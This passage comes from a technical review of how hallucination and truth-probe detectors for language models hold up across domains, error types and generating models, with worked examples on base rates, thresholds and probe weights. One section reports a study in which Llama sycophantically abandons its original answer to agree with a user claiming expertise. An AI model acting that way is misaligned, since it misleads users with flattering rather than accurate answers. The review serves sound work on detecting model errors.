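| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Precision |
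|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 320/440 = 73% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 40/230 = 17% |

In the first domain, nearly three alarms in four are right. In the second, five in six are false. In general, if the detector catches a share $r$ of errors and flags a share $f$ of correct outputs, and a share $p$ of all outputs are wrong, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

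When 5% of outputs are wrong, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 20% of correct outputs to 1.6% to get back to 73% precision while still catching 80% of the errors.

Error rates vary this much in practice. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, 52% of LLaMA-2 7B's answers in RAGTruth's question-answering task contain errors, compared with 4% of GPT-4's. If the detector in the example worked equally well on both models, 81% of its alarms would be right for LLaMA and 15% for GPT-4. A team that tests a detector on a weak model and then uses it with a strong one should expect a much larger share of its alarms to be false, even if the detector transfers perfectly.

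In *HalluScan* (2026), researchers chose an alarm threshold for each of six detection methods in one domain, then applied it in others. In the science domain, 186 of 200 outputs were wrong, compared with 5 of 200 in the common-sense domain. Thresholds from domains with many errors got F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains and 0.06 on common sense. Flagging every common-sense output would have scored about 0.05. The researchers conclude that error rates affected transfer more than the choice of method did.

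A detector's scores can also shift between domains. If every output in a new domain scored 0.3 higher than a similar output in the old one, the shift wouldn't change the ranking within the new domain or the AUROC. But a threshold of 0.5 would now flag every output that would have scored above 0.2 in the old domain, including many correct ones.

Labelled outputs from the new domain would reveal either problem and help set a better threshold, but many outputs need labels when errors are rare. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten errors, too few to estimate precisely what share of errors the detector catches.

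## Transfer between kinds of error and between language models

The smallest change of domain is from one kind of detail to another, with everything else left the same.

### From one citation field to another

Chen and colleagues trained each of their citation probes for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the tokens of a single citation field. To test transfer, they applied each probe to the other fields, checking, for example, whether the author probe scored wrong titles higher than right ones. Performance fell from 0.812–0.922 on the probes' own fields to 0.46–0.59 on the others, an even sharper drop than Vaddi and Vaddi found between domains. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents each field's errors differently.

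The main objection is that the input changed along with the kind of error. The author probe was trained only on pieces of people's names, but it is tested on title words or the digits of a year. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises slightly for any wrong detail, and another rises sharply for names that don't belong together. The probe will rely mostly on the second number, because it separates right and wrong names better. In title tokens, the second number varies for unrelated reasons, enough to mask the first number's effect on the probe's output. The probe would then score about 0.5 on titles even though the model had a signal common to both fields.

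The results by layer suggest that something like this happened. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, where it scored 0.830, and fell to 0.790 by layer 62. At such an early layer, a hidden state still mostly reflects the token and its neighbours, so the probe may largely have been detecting which year the model wrote. That would be a useful clue because references with recent dates fail more often, but surnames offer no equivalent clue. By contrast, the author probe's score rose in the middle layers, from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, so some of its signal seems to need more processing.

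Training one probe on four fields and applying it to the fifth would be a fairer test, because it would favour cues the four share. Reading every field's errors from the same token, such as the last one in the reference, would also remove the difference in input.

Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer test on Mistral-Small-24B. The probes again did well on their own fields, but transfer between fields was noticeably better than in Qwen. The tokens differed just as much in this test, so a change of input doesn't always ruin transfer. The near-chance scores are therefore at least partly specific to Qwen.

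### Switching off neurons

Chen and colleagues also looked for individual neurons in Qwen whose activity predicted errors in each field. They fitted a sparse classifier to each of 20 random halves of the training data. They kept a neuron if the classifier selected it in more than 60% of the fits and if higher activity meant a higher chance of error. Of about 1.77 million neurons, this left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

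They then switched off the neurons for one field at a time and had the model write new references. Each condition produced about 100 references, with five per prompt across ten topics and two citation styles. The table gives the percentage of correct entries.

| Neurons switched off | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| Title | 82.8 | 20.2 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 55.6 |
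| Authors | 69.1 | 23.7 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Year | 77.8 | 23.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 59.6 |
| Venue | 73.2 | 20.6 | 40.2 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| DOI | 77.1 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 55.2 |
| Random | 59.9 | 15.3 | 40.8 | 35.2 | 49.1 |

Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy by 6.2. Each gain amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the DOI neurons barely changed DOI accuracy, while year and venue accuracy fell when their respective neurons were off.

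Some other fields improved just as much. Without the year neurons, author accuracy rose by 5.7 points and DOI accuracy by 5.0, while year accuracy fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fields share some neurons. With so few references, chance could also produce changes of this size. A correct title may also help the model recall the right authors and year, so fixing one field could improve others even if they share no neurons.

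The significance test can't settle this. Switching off the field's own neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields, and about equal results in the fifth (p = 0.062). Chen and colleagues dropped the tie, and a one-sided signed-rank test on four differences can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, so even the strongest possible result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

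The random control is also a poor comparison because it made the model less accurate in all five fields (p = 0.031), including by 16.4 points for titles. An intervention could therefore outperform this control without improving citations.

Amplifying the neurons gave a clearer result. When Chen and colleagues multiplied each field's neurons by four, accuracy in that field fell in all five cases (p = 0.031). But amplifying the title neurons cut title accuracy to 4.7%, author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a mechanism for wrong titles. They tested random neurons only by switching them off, not by amplifying them, so it's unclear how much harm amplifying any 224 neurons would do. The DOI neurons were the most specific. Amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy to 38.1% and raised accuracy in the other four fields.

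Most of the interventions affected several fields at once, so errors in different fields may share causes that the probes missed. These experiments therefore don't show that each field's errors have a separate cause.

### One probe for many kinds of detail

A probe can also learn from many kinds of detail at once. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked open models for long answers full of entities, meaning names, dates, numbers and citations, on subjects including law, medicine and history. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and labelled it supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations. To be labelled supported, an entity also had to be right in its context, so the labels cover corruptions as well as fabrications.

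A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a larger check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the correct entities it examined. At these rates, if a fifth of the entities in a real answer were wrong, about 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be on correct entities. Counting unverifiable entities as hallucinations may also teach a probe to flag real but obscure entities, because they are hard to verify.

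The linear probe scores each token using the model's internal states at a layer near the end, and an entity gets the highest score among its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong. A second version adds LoRA, a set of small trainable adjustments to the model's weights. This can make errors easier to detect, but it also slightly changes the model's internal states.

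The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact asks for long factual answers, HealthBench contains medical conversations, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Test set | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.810 |
| MATH | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

The probes never trained on HealthBench, but their training data included other medical questions, so HealthBench tests a new style of question more than a new subject. The TriviaQA score is inflated because Obeso and colleagues trained on other TriviaQA questions and kept only those that the model always got right or always got wrong. Even the LoRA probe missed more than a quarter of the wrong entities in LongFact at a threshold that flagged 10% of the correct ones.

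With Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes transferred better from long answers to trivia than the reverse. On trivia, a probe trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of one trained on trivia. On long answers, a probe trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind one trained on long answers, however many training examples it had. One likely reason is that a trivia probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help it find a single wrong date in an otherwise correct long answer.

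The result on mathematics is the most surprising, because the solutions contain no entities of the kind in the training data. Obeso and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness more generally. Solution length may also explain part of the result. They scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which gives longer solutions more chances to score high, and hard problems tend to need longer solutions. Comparing the probes with a predictor that uses only length would show how much this matters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.845 on mathematics, slightly less than semantic entropy at 0.852.

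For the same model, the probes did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and the other common types of entity. This is compatible with the failure of Chen's probes to transfer between fields, because a probe can combine separate signals for different kinds of error. For example, if one number in the hidden state rises only for wrong dates and another only for wrong names, a probe that adds the two would catch both. Training a probe on every type except dates and then testing it on dates would distinguish a shared signal from a collection of separate ones.

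### When another model wrote the text

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe works on text from another model. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, on that model's own answers. Each model then read answers written by the other four while its probe scored them. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of that for models reading their own text.

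The Llama probe always took Llama's hidden states as input, even when Llama was processing an answer written by Gemma, so there was no mismatch between different models' hidden states.

A probe can also learn from another model's text. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. This is useful because labelling by web search is expensive, and one labelled collection can be used to train several detectors.

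Larger models were better detectors whichever model generated the text, though their LoRA probes also had more trainable weights. Text from larger models was harder to check. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model states some correct facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned and so can't distinguish from made-up ones.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses a separate observer model to read every response, so the method can check models whose internals are inaccessible, such as GPT-4. The observer reads the source passages, the question and the finished response, but generates no text. The method averages the observer's hidden states over the response tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and gives these to a linear probe. The probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, so it detects claims that the source passages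 don't support, though those claims may be true.

The probes scored between 0.879 and 0.894 on the combined responses of six generators, using four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Differences in error rates between generators inflate these scores, as they did for earlier detectors on RAGTruth. When each generator's responses were scored separately, the best observer averaged 0.857, ranging from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B.

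The probes had trained on examples from all six generators, so Rathmayr and colleagues retrained them without one generator, using the same amount of data. The average AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.004. However, each RAGTruth prompt went to all six generators, so the probes had still trained on other models' responses to the test prompts. When the researchers also excluded the test prompts from training, leaving out a generator lowered AUROC by 0.003 on average (interval: a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013).

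Keeping the amount of data unchanged also changes how many responses come from each of the other generators. The researchers measured that effect separately at only 0.001. They conclude that leaving a generator out of training lowers performance by at most about 0.02.

That bound may be too optimistic for a truly new model. The generators were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, so every model except Mistral had a close relative left in the training data. All six date from 2023. The probe also didn't flag errors reliably, even though it ranked responses well. For the two GPT models, where only about 10% of responses contained errors, its F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40.

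Changing the dataset lowered the probes' scores much more than changing the generator did. The same probes scored 0.770 to 0.838 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's. They scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's question answering, but this is weak evidence of transfer because a detector can do well there without using the source.

Scores fell even further when the kind of error changed. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes to predict whether short answers were correct, without source passages. On RAGTruth, these probes scored between 0.642 and 0.723, despite having far more training examples. Other settings, such as the layer and the numerical precision, also differed, but they probably account for only part of the drop.

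### Why a new author matters less than a new field

The sentence "Tiztoutine is a town in Niger" is false whichever model writes it. An observer that reads the sentence in the same context also computes the same hidden states, whoever the author is. Changing the generator therefore changes only how often the observer meets each kind of text. Write $x$ for a text together with its prompt, and $y$ for whether it contains an error. For generators A and B,

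$$P_A(x, y) = P_A(x)\,P(y \mid x), \qquad P_B(x, y) = P_B(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A detector tries to learn the second factor, which is the same in both. If it has learned that factor well, and B's texts resemble those it trained on, it should work on B too. This also helps explain why Naser's text classifier lost little performance, on average, on citations from unseen models.

A probe trained on author names is not guaranteed to work on years. Year tokens are unlike any in its training data, and what makes an author list suspicious may be unrelated to what makes a year suspicious.

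The argument has a gap, because an observer lacks some of the information that determines whether a text is true. Suppose it flags names it doesn't recognise. Of 100 unfamiliar names from a weak generator, perhaps 80 are invented. A stronger generator can name more real but obscure people, so perhaps only 40 of 100 are invented. The observer's hidden states could look the same in both cases, but the correct probability that a name is invented would be 80% for the weak generator and 40% for the stronger one. This would explain the lower scores on text from larger models, and it suggests that a small observer would do worse on text from a system that has learned many more facts. The problem should be milder when the observer compares a response with supplied passages, because the evidence is in the prompt.

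### The writer's uncertainty or the reader's judgement

If another model can detect the errors almost as well, a probe may not need access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. A hidden state depends only on the tokens so far, so a model that rereads its answer after the same prompt has the same hidden states as when it wrote it. The probes of Chen and colleagues didn't use those original states, because the references were put in a new format with added tags. The important question is whether the writing model's states contain useful information about its own knowledge that another model's states lack.

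In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the question alone. On full sets of factual questions, probes on Qwen's and Llama's own hidden states predicted their correctness no better than probes on another model's states, and probes on Gemma's own states were only slightly better.

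Ashuach and colleagues argue that a model's internal states carry information about its own correctness that other models' states lack, but that agreement between models hides this. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so evidence that Gemma will answer correctly is also good evidence that Llama will. When they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own states predicted its correctness better than another model's states did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was modest, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in a version of the test that also compared against a larger model's states. There was no advantage on mathematics.

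This is good evidence that a model's states carry some information about what that particular model knows. But the test exaggerates how useful the information is for detection. On questions where the two models differ, any sign that the outside model knows the answer favors the wrong prediction, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Someone choosing a detector would learn more from the full question sets, where the advantage of using the model's own states was small or absent.

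Once an answer is written, detectors can use a different language model to judge its text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where an unsupported passage begins in Mistral-7B's answers. The best classifier using hidden states from SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of Mistral's size, reached an AUPRC of 0.242. The best using Mistral's own hidden states reached 0.221, and guessing would give 0.005.

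The test data contained only 57 such tokens, the researchers trained each classifier only once, and two of the five types of classifier did better with Mistral's states. This is too little evidence to show that other models' states are better for detecting these errors. Still, if Mistral's states held a strong signal about these errors that other models' states lacked, a much smaller model's states should have struggled to match them. The answers came from RAGTruth, where the model reading them also has the passages to compare them with, so the result may not carry over to facts that the model would have to supply from its training.

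A probe may also rely on features of the answer that anyone can see. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a 2026 study of models that write conclusions from given premises, ten visible features such as length and completeness reached an AUROC of 0.947 for a model with 4 billion parameters, while probes on its hidden states reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so their errors were unusually easy to see. An invented reference is usually complete, so it shows fewer visible signs of error.

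The entity study doesn't settle whether a probe has a small private advantage on its own model's text. The differences between own-model and cross-model scores were small and also depended on how hard each model's text was to check. Any advantage could also come from training, because a probe trained on its own model's answers may have learned their style and typical errors. To separate this familiarity from private knowledge, researchers could train probes for two equally capable models on the same labelled answers from one of them, then compare the probes on new answers from that model.

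## Whether errors share one signal

If every kind of error produced the same signal inside a model, one probe could in principle detect both wrong dates in history and wrong doses in medicine. Vaddi and Vaddi suspect that looking for such a signal is misguided, because the classifiers they trained in one domain mostly failed in the others. Other researchers have found directions in the hidden states that separate true from false statements even on topics absent from the training data, though this conflicts less with Vaddi and Vaddi's finding than it seems to.

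### The argument for one signal

The case for a universal detector rests on three premises:

1. The same internal event precedes errors in every domain.
2. A linear probe can read that event from the hidden states.
3. A detector trained in one domain learns to recognise that event, rather than something else that accompanies errors there.

Factual errors probably don't all share one cause. Simhi and colleagues found that errors a model makes despite knowing the answer respond to steering much more than errors it makes because it lacks the knowledge. Miscounting the letters in a word has yet another cause. But different causes could still produce the same state in the model, such as low confidence in the answer, and a detector only needs to pick up that state.

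There is better evidence that language models can encode truth in a form readable by a linear probe. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps, then over a much longer period learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later words. This fits Azaria and Mitchell's argument that a model needs some record of whether a sentence was true. However, even if a linear probe can detect truth in every domain, it could need different weights in each.

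The weakest assumption is that a detector trained in one domain learns a signal that errors share across domains. A detector learns whatever best separates wrong from correct outputs in its training data, which on RAGTruth can be the type of task. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It classified 82.3% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gets 50%. The probe might have learned to classify familiar-sounding answers as wrong, which would work poorly on other datasets.

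### How a shared signal can fail to transfer

The opposite argument is that a probe would transfer if errors shared a signal, and since probes often don't transfer, errors must come from separate mechanisms. This assumes that a probe relies on the shared signal whenever there is one.

Suppose a model has two independent features, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. The shared feature is higher by 1, on average, for wrong outputs than for correct ones in every domain. The local feature is higher by 3 for wrong outputs in the training domain, but may behave differently elsewhere. The best linear detector for the training domain gives the features weights of 1 and 3. If the class differences in a domain are $d_s$ and $d_l$, then

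$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1\cdot d_s + 3\cdot d_l}{\sqrt{2\,(1^2+3^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The 2 is there because AUROC compares two randomly chosen outputs, and both scores vary.

| Local feature in the tested domain | $d_l$ | Average score difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 3 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Carries no information | 0 | 1 | 0.59 |
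| Weakly reversed | −1 | −2 | 0.33 |
| Fully reversed | −3 | −8 | 0.04 |

A detector that used only the shared feature would score 0.76 in every domain. The trained detector can also use this feature, but it gives so much weight to the local one that it barely beats guessing in some domains and does worse than guessing in others. Poor scores like these therefore don't show that a shared signal is missing.

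In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest a real feature whose relationship to truth could reverse, the close association between two things, such as Beijing and China. A close association goes with truth in statements that a city is in a country, but with falsehood in statements that a city is *not* in a country.

*Truth is Universal* attributed the failure on negated statements to a direction that reverses under negation, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the layer. The researchers trained a probe at each layer on simple factual statements, then tested it on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. On negated ones, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those at middle layers did well. Someone who tested only layer 8 could therefore have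 concluded that plain and negated statements share no signal, even though the middle layers show one. Scores on plain statements wouldn't have revealed which layer was better.

The example shows only that a shared signal is possible. The six-domain study gives a small hint of one, since the 95% interval for its average cross-domain AUROC was 0.545 to 0.581. If the classifiers had used only domain-specific features whose link to errors was as likely to reverse in a new domain as to hold, the average should have been about 0.5. But the shared signal could be something as ordinary as the difficulty of the question.

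### Probes that point in different directions

The other main argument for separate mechanisms comes from comparing the probes' weights. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on three small models' answers to seven question sets, which covered general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and arithmetic. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs had a similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets.

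A cosine similarity below 0.5 is weak evidence that two probes have nothing in common. If two domains share a feature, as in the example, but each also has its own local feature, their probes would have the weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and a similarity of 0.1. Two random vectors with 3,584 entries, the number used for Qwen, would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Real probes could be more similar than that by chance, because hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, but 0.4 would still be a considerable overlap.

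Probes can also transfer well when their weights look unrelated. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of true and false statements. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world, although the cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was close to zero. The model's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions. Weights in the other directions hardly affect a probe's scores, but they do affect its cosine similarity to other probes.

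Ying and colleagues propose a corrected measure. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, and test data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the new domain ranks that domain's outputs almost perfectly, any other probe with similar scores must rank them well too. Calculating the measure also requires a probe trained on the new domain, so researchers can't use it to predict whether a detector will transfer to a domain without labels.

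Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes and found that most pairs of probes had less than 15% of their selected dimensions in common. In the example, a penalty strong enough to remove the weight of 1 but not the weight of 3 would leave the two probes with no features in common, even though a shared feature exists. Sparse selections are unstable even within one domain, where two of Vaddi and Vaddi's runs shared, on average, only 47% of the neurons that either had selected.

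### Leaving a domain out

A better test is to train a detector on several domains and test it on one left out. Suppose every domain has the shared feature and its own local feature, and the detector weights each feature by its average class difference across the training domains. With ten training domains, the shared feature keeps its weight of 1, but each local feature has a weight of only 0.3. In a new domain where the old local features carry no information, the AUROC is 0.70, compared with 0.59 after training on one domain. With 40 training domains it is 0.74, close to the limit of 0.76. However, the AUROC within the training domains falls from 0.99 with one domain to 0.84 with ten. Without a shared feature, the AUROC in the new domain would stay at 0.50 regardless of the number of training domains.

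Marks and Tegmark trained probes on only one or two datasets at a time, but tested some of them on very different subjects. In LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their opposites ("smaller than") correctly classified over 95% of statements about what Spanish words mean. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on other datasets, as we would expect if the probes had relied on a feature whose relation to truth reverses between datasets.

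Likelihood alone can't account for the success of the truth probes. LLaMA-2-70B gave true statements about Spanish words higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.95 between truth and log probability), but it did the opposite when the statements were negated (−0.89). Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text also did worse than guessing on some datasets.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler left out whole topics. They had plain and negated statements on six topics, such as chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, and trained on five at a time. In Llama 3 8B, logistic regression classified 94.6% of the statements on the remaining topic correctly. Their own method, which learns the general direction separately from the one that reverses under negation, got 93.9%. The mixture of plain and negated statements therefore seems to have mattered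 more than the special method. They approximate the hidden state of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average state for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction is $t_G$, and $t_P$ is the direction that reverses for negated statements. Topics can form separate clusters, each around its own $\mu_i$, and still share $t_G$. This weakens another argument by Azizian and colleagues, which is based on hidden states from different tasks forming distinct clusters.

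The researchers also found features specific to one topic. After removing both directions from the hidden states, they could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, but that probe failed on other topics.

Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They grouped 49 datasets into 17 tasks and trained probes for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks. They then tested the probes on eight datasets from the other three tasks: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression and of asking the model whether the answer is correct.

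| Method | All eight test sets | Three sets of factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the other tasks | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Also trained on related datasets from the tested task | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| Also trained on the tested dataset | 79.1% | 74.9% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 69.5% |

The probe did much better than guessing on unseen tasks, and its accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks. It did about as well with only ten examples from each dataset as with 800. This fits the example above, since more data from the same domain wouldn't show that a feature works only in that domain. But on factual questions the probe was barely better than asking the model, so the shared signal it found may add little to the model's own answers.

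Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a probe on six of their seven question sets and tested it on the seventh. Whichever set they held out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that set. Even the best combination of the other six sets' probes, found using labels from the held-out set, did worse than that set's own probe.

A drop of this kind doesn't rule out a shared signal. In the example, the best combination of probes from six other domains would score 0.67 in a new domain, far below the 0.99 of a probe trained there but better than guessing. The drops show that training on a mixture of tasks didn't make up for the lack of labels from the new task.

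### Training on everything

Ying and colleagues argue that signals range from general to specific. Their probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes failed on sycophantic answers, scoring about 0.55. In these answers, Llama dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, which the researchers take as proof that a general direction exists.

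This test doesn't establish that, because the joint probe was also trained on the sycophantic answers. Suppose seven domains have nothing in common, and each has its own feature with a class difference of 6. A detector that weights the seven features equally would score 0.95 in each of them and 0.50 in an eighth. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones.

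Their attempts to change the model's answers are consistent with that. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, but they provide no evidence that the model relies on the general direction when it answers.

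Their lowest transfer score, 0.28, is weaker evidence against a shared signal than it looks. The model had been told to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe that learned anything about truth from those labels would rank ordinary true and false statements backwards and so score low.

### Recognising a falsehood or lacking a fact

The studies also disagree because they use different kinds of error. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that the models very probably understood. In Liu and colleagues' data, most wrong answers were incorrect multiple-choice options or falsehoods that GPT-4 wrote. A probe trained on such falsehoods can rely on the conflict between them and what the model knows, but there is no such conflict when the model never learned the fact.

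A direction found using false statements supplied to a model may therefore transfer well between subjects and still miss many names and dates that a model invents. It would be more useful for detecting errors a model makes despite knowing the right answer, though it can miss those too, as with the sycophantic answers. Llama may have been uncertain about some of those answers from the start, since it gave in less often when it was more confident.

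For models' own mistakes, the best evidence of a shared signal comes from short factual questions. Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred between TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not well between these sets and biomedical questions. Zhang and colleagues found moderate transfer between four question-answering sets. Yao and colleagues' probe, however, transferred well from general questions to biomedical ones, where SAPLMA mostly failed. The hidden states therefore contained information useful for both kinds of question that SAPLMA largely missed, though much of it may concern how hard a question is.

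### What improves a detector in a new domain

Varied training data has the largest measured benefit. Liu and colleagues' probe rose from 54.4% to 69.2% on the same eight datasets when they trained it on 41 datasets instead of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is unusual, so the gain would probably have been smaller from a more typical starting dataset. Variety doesn't require many labels, since ten examples from each of the 41 datasets is only 410. Fine-tuning the whole model on the varied data reached 77.7%, but a model fine-tuned on a single task did worse than the probes.

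Labels from the new domain raised accuracy by a further 9.8 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from summaries, where accuracy rose from 72.3% to 93.0%. GPT-4 appears to have written the false summaries, so the probe may have learned to recognise its style. Accuracy on factual questions rose by only 4.2 points. A simpler probe, whose direction runs from the average false example to the average true one, gained just 1.2 points across all eight sets.

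These gains came from adding up to 800 labelled examples from each tested dataset, so they don't show whether a few dozen would help. Labels from the new domain don't always help. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself. Labels did help ReDeEP, whose AUROC rose by 0.12 when Dubanowska and colleagues chose its settings on the new dataset.

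A small labelled sample can at least reveal a detector that works backwards, rating correct outputs as more likely to be wrong than the ones that are. With 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs, a random detector would score below 0.39 about one time in 40, so a score of 0.33 would be a clear warning. But if only 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 50 wrong ones means labelling about 1,000 outputs.

Resetting the threshold can correct for shifted scores, but none of these studies measures its benefit separately. *Truth is Universal* comes closest, finding that plain and negated statements needed slightly different thresholds. The method that allows for this correctly classified 93.8% of 104 role-play responses as lies or honest replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. However, the two methods also used different directions, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

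Marks and Tegmark removed shifts between datasets, without using labels, by subtracting each dataset's average hidden state. This works when about half the statements are false, as in most of their datasets, but it can cause many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a detector gives correct outputs an average score of 0 and wrong ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If half the outputs are wrong, the overall average is 1, and a threshold there catches 84% of errors and flags 16% of correct outputs. If 5% are wrong, the average is 0.1, and a threshold there flags 46% of correct outputs, so only about one in ten flagged outputs is an error.

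### When to look the fact up

For citations, software packages and published court cases, a database lookup is usually better than a probe. It doesn't depend on the model's hidden states, so it avoids most problems with transfer, although databases cover some fields better than others. In Xu and colleagues' test, title searches matched nearly all references from real papers, and no probe has come close to that in a new domain.

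A lookup also makes more sense when the model probably never learned the fact. A detector cannot supply it, so the model would have to look it up or decline to answer.

If lookups are slow or expensive, a detector can help choose which claims to check. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct claims would find 40 errors in 230 lookups. If the detector moves to a domain where its AUROC is 0.59, as in the example, and still flags 20% of correct claims, it would catch about 15 errors in 205 lookups. Checking 205 claims at random would find about ten.

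Because the detector is so little better than checking claims at random, it would be better to look up the claims that could do the most harm if wrong. Each lookup also labels a claim from the new domain, so the first few hundred would show whether the detector works there and provide data for retraining it.
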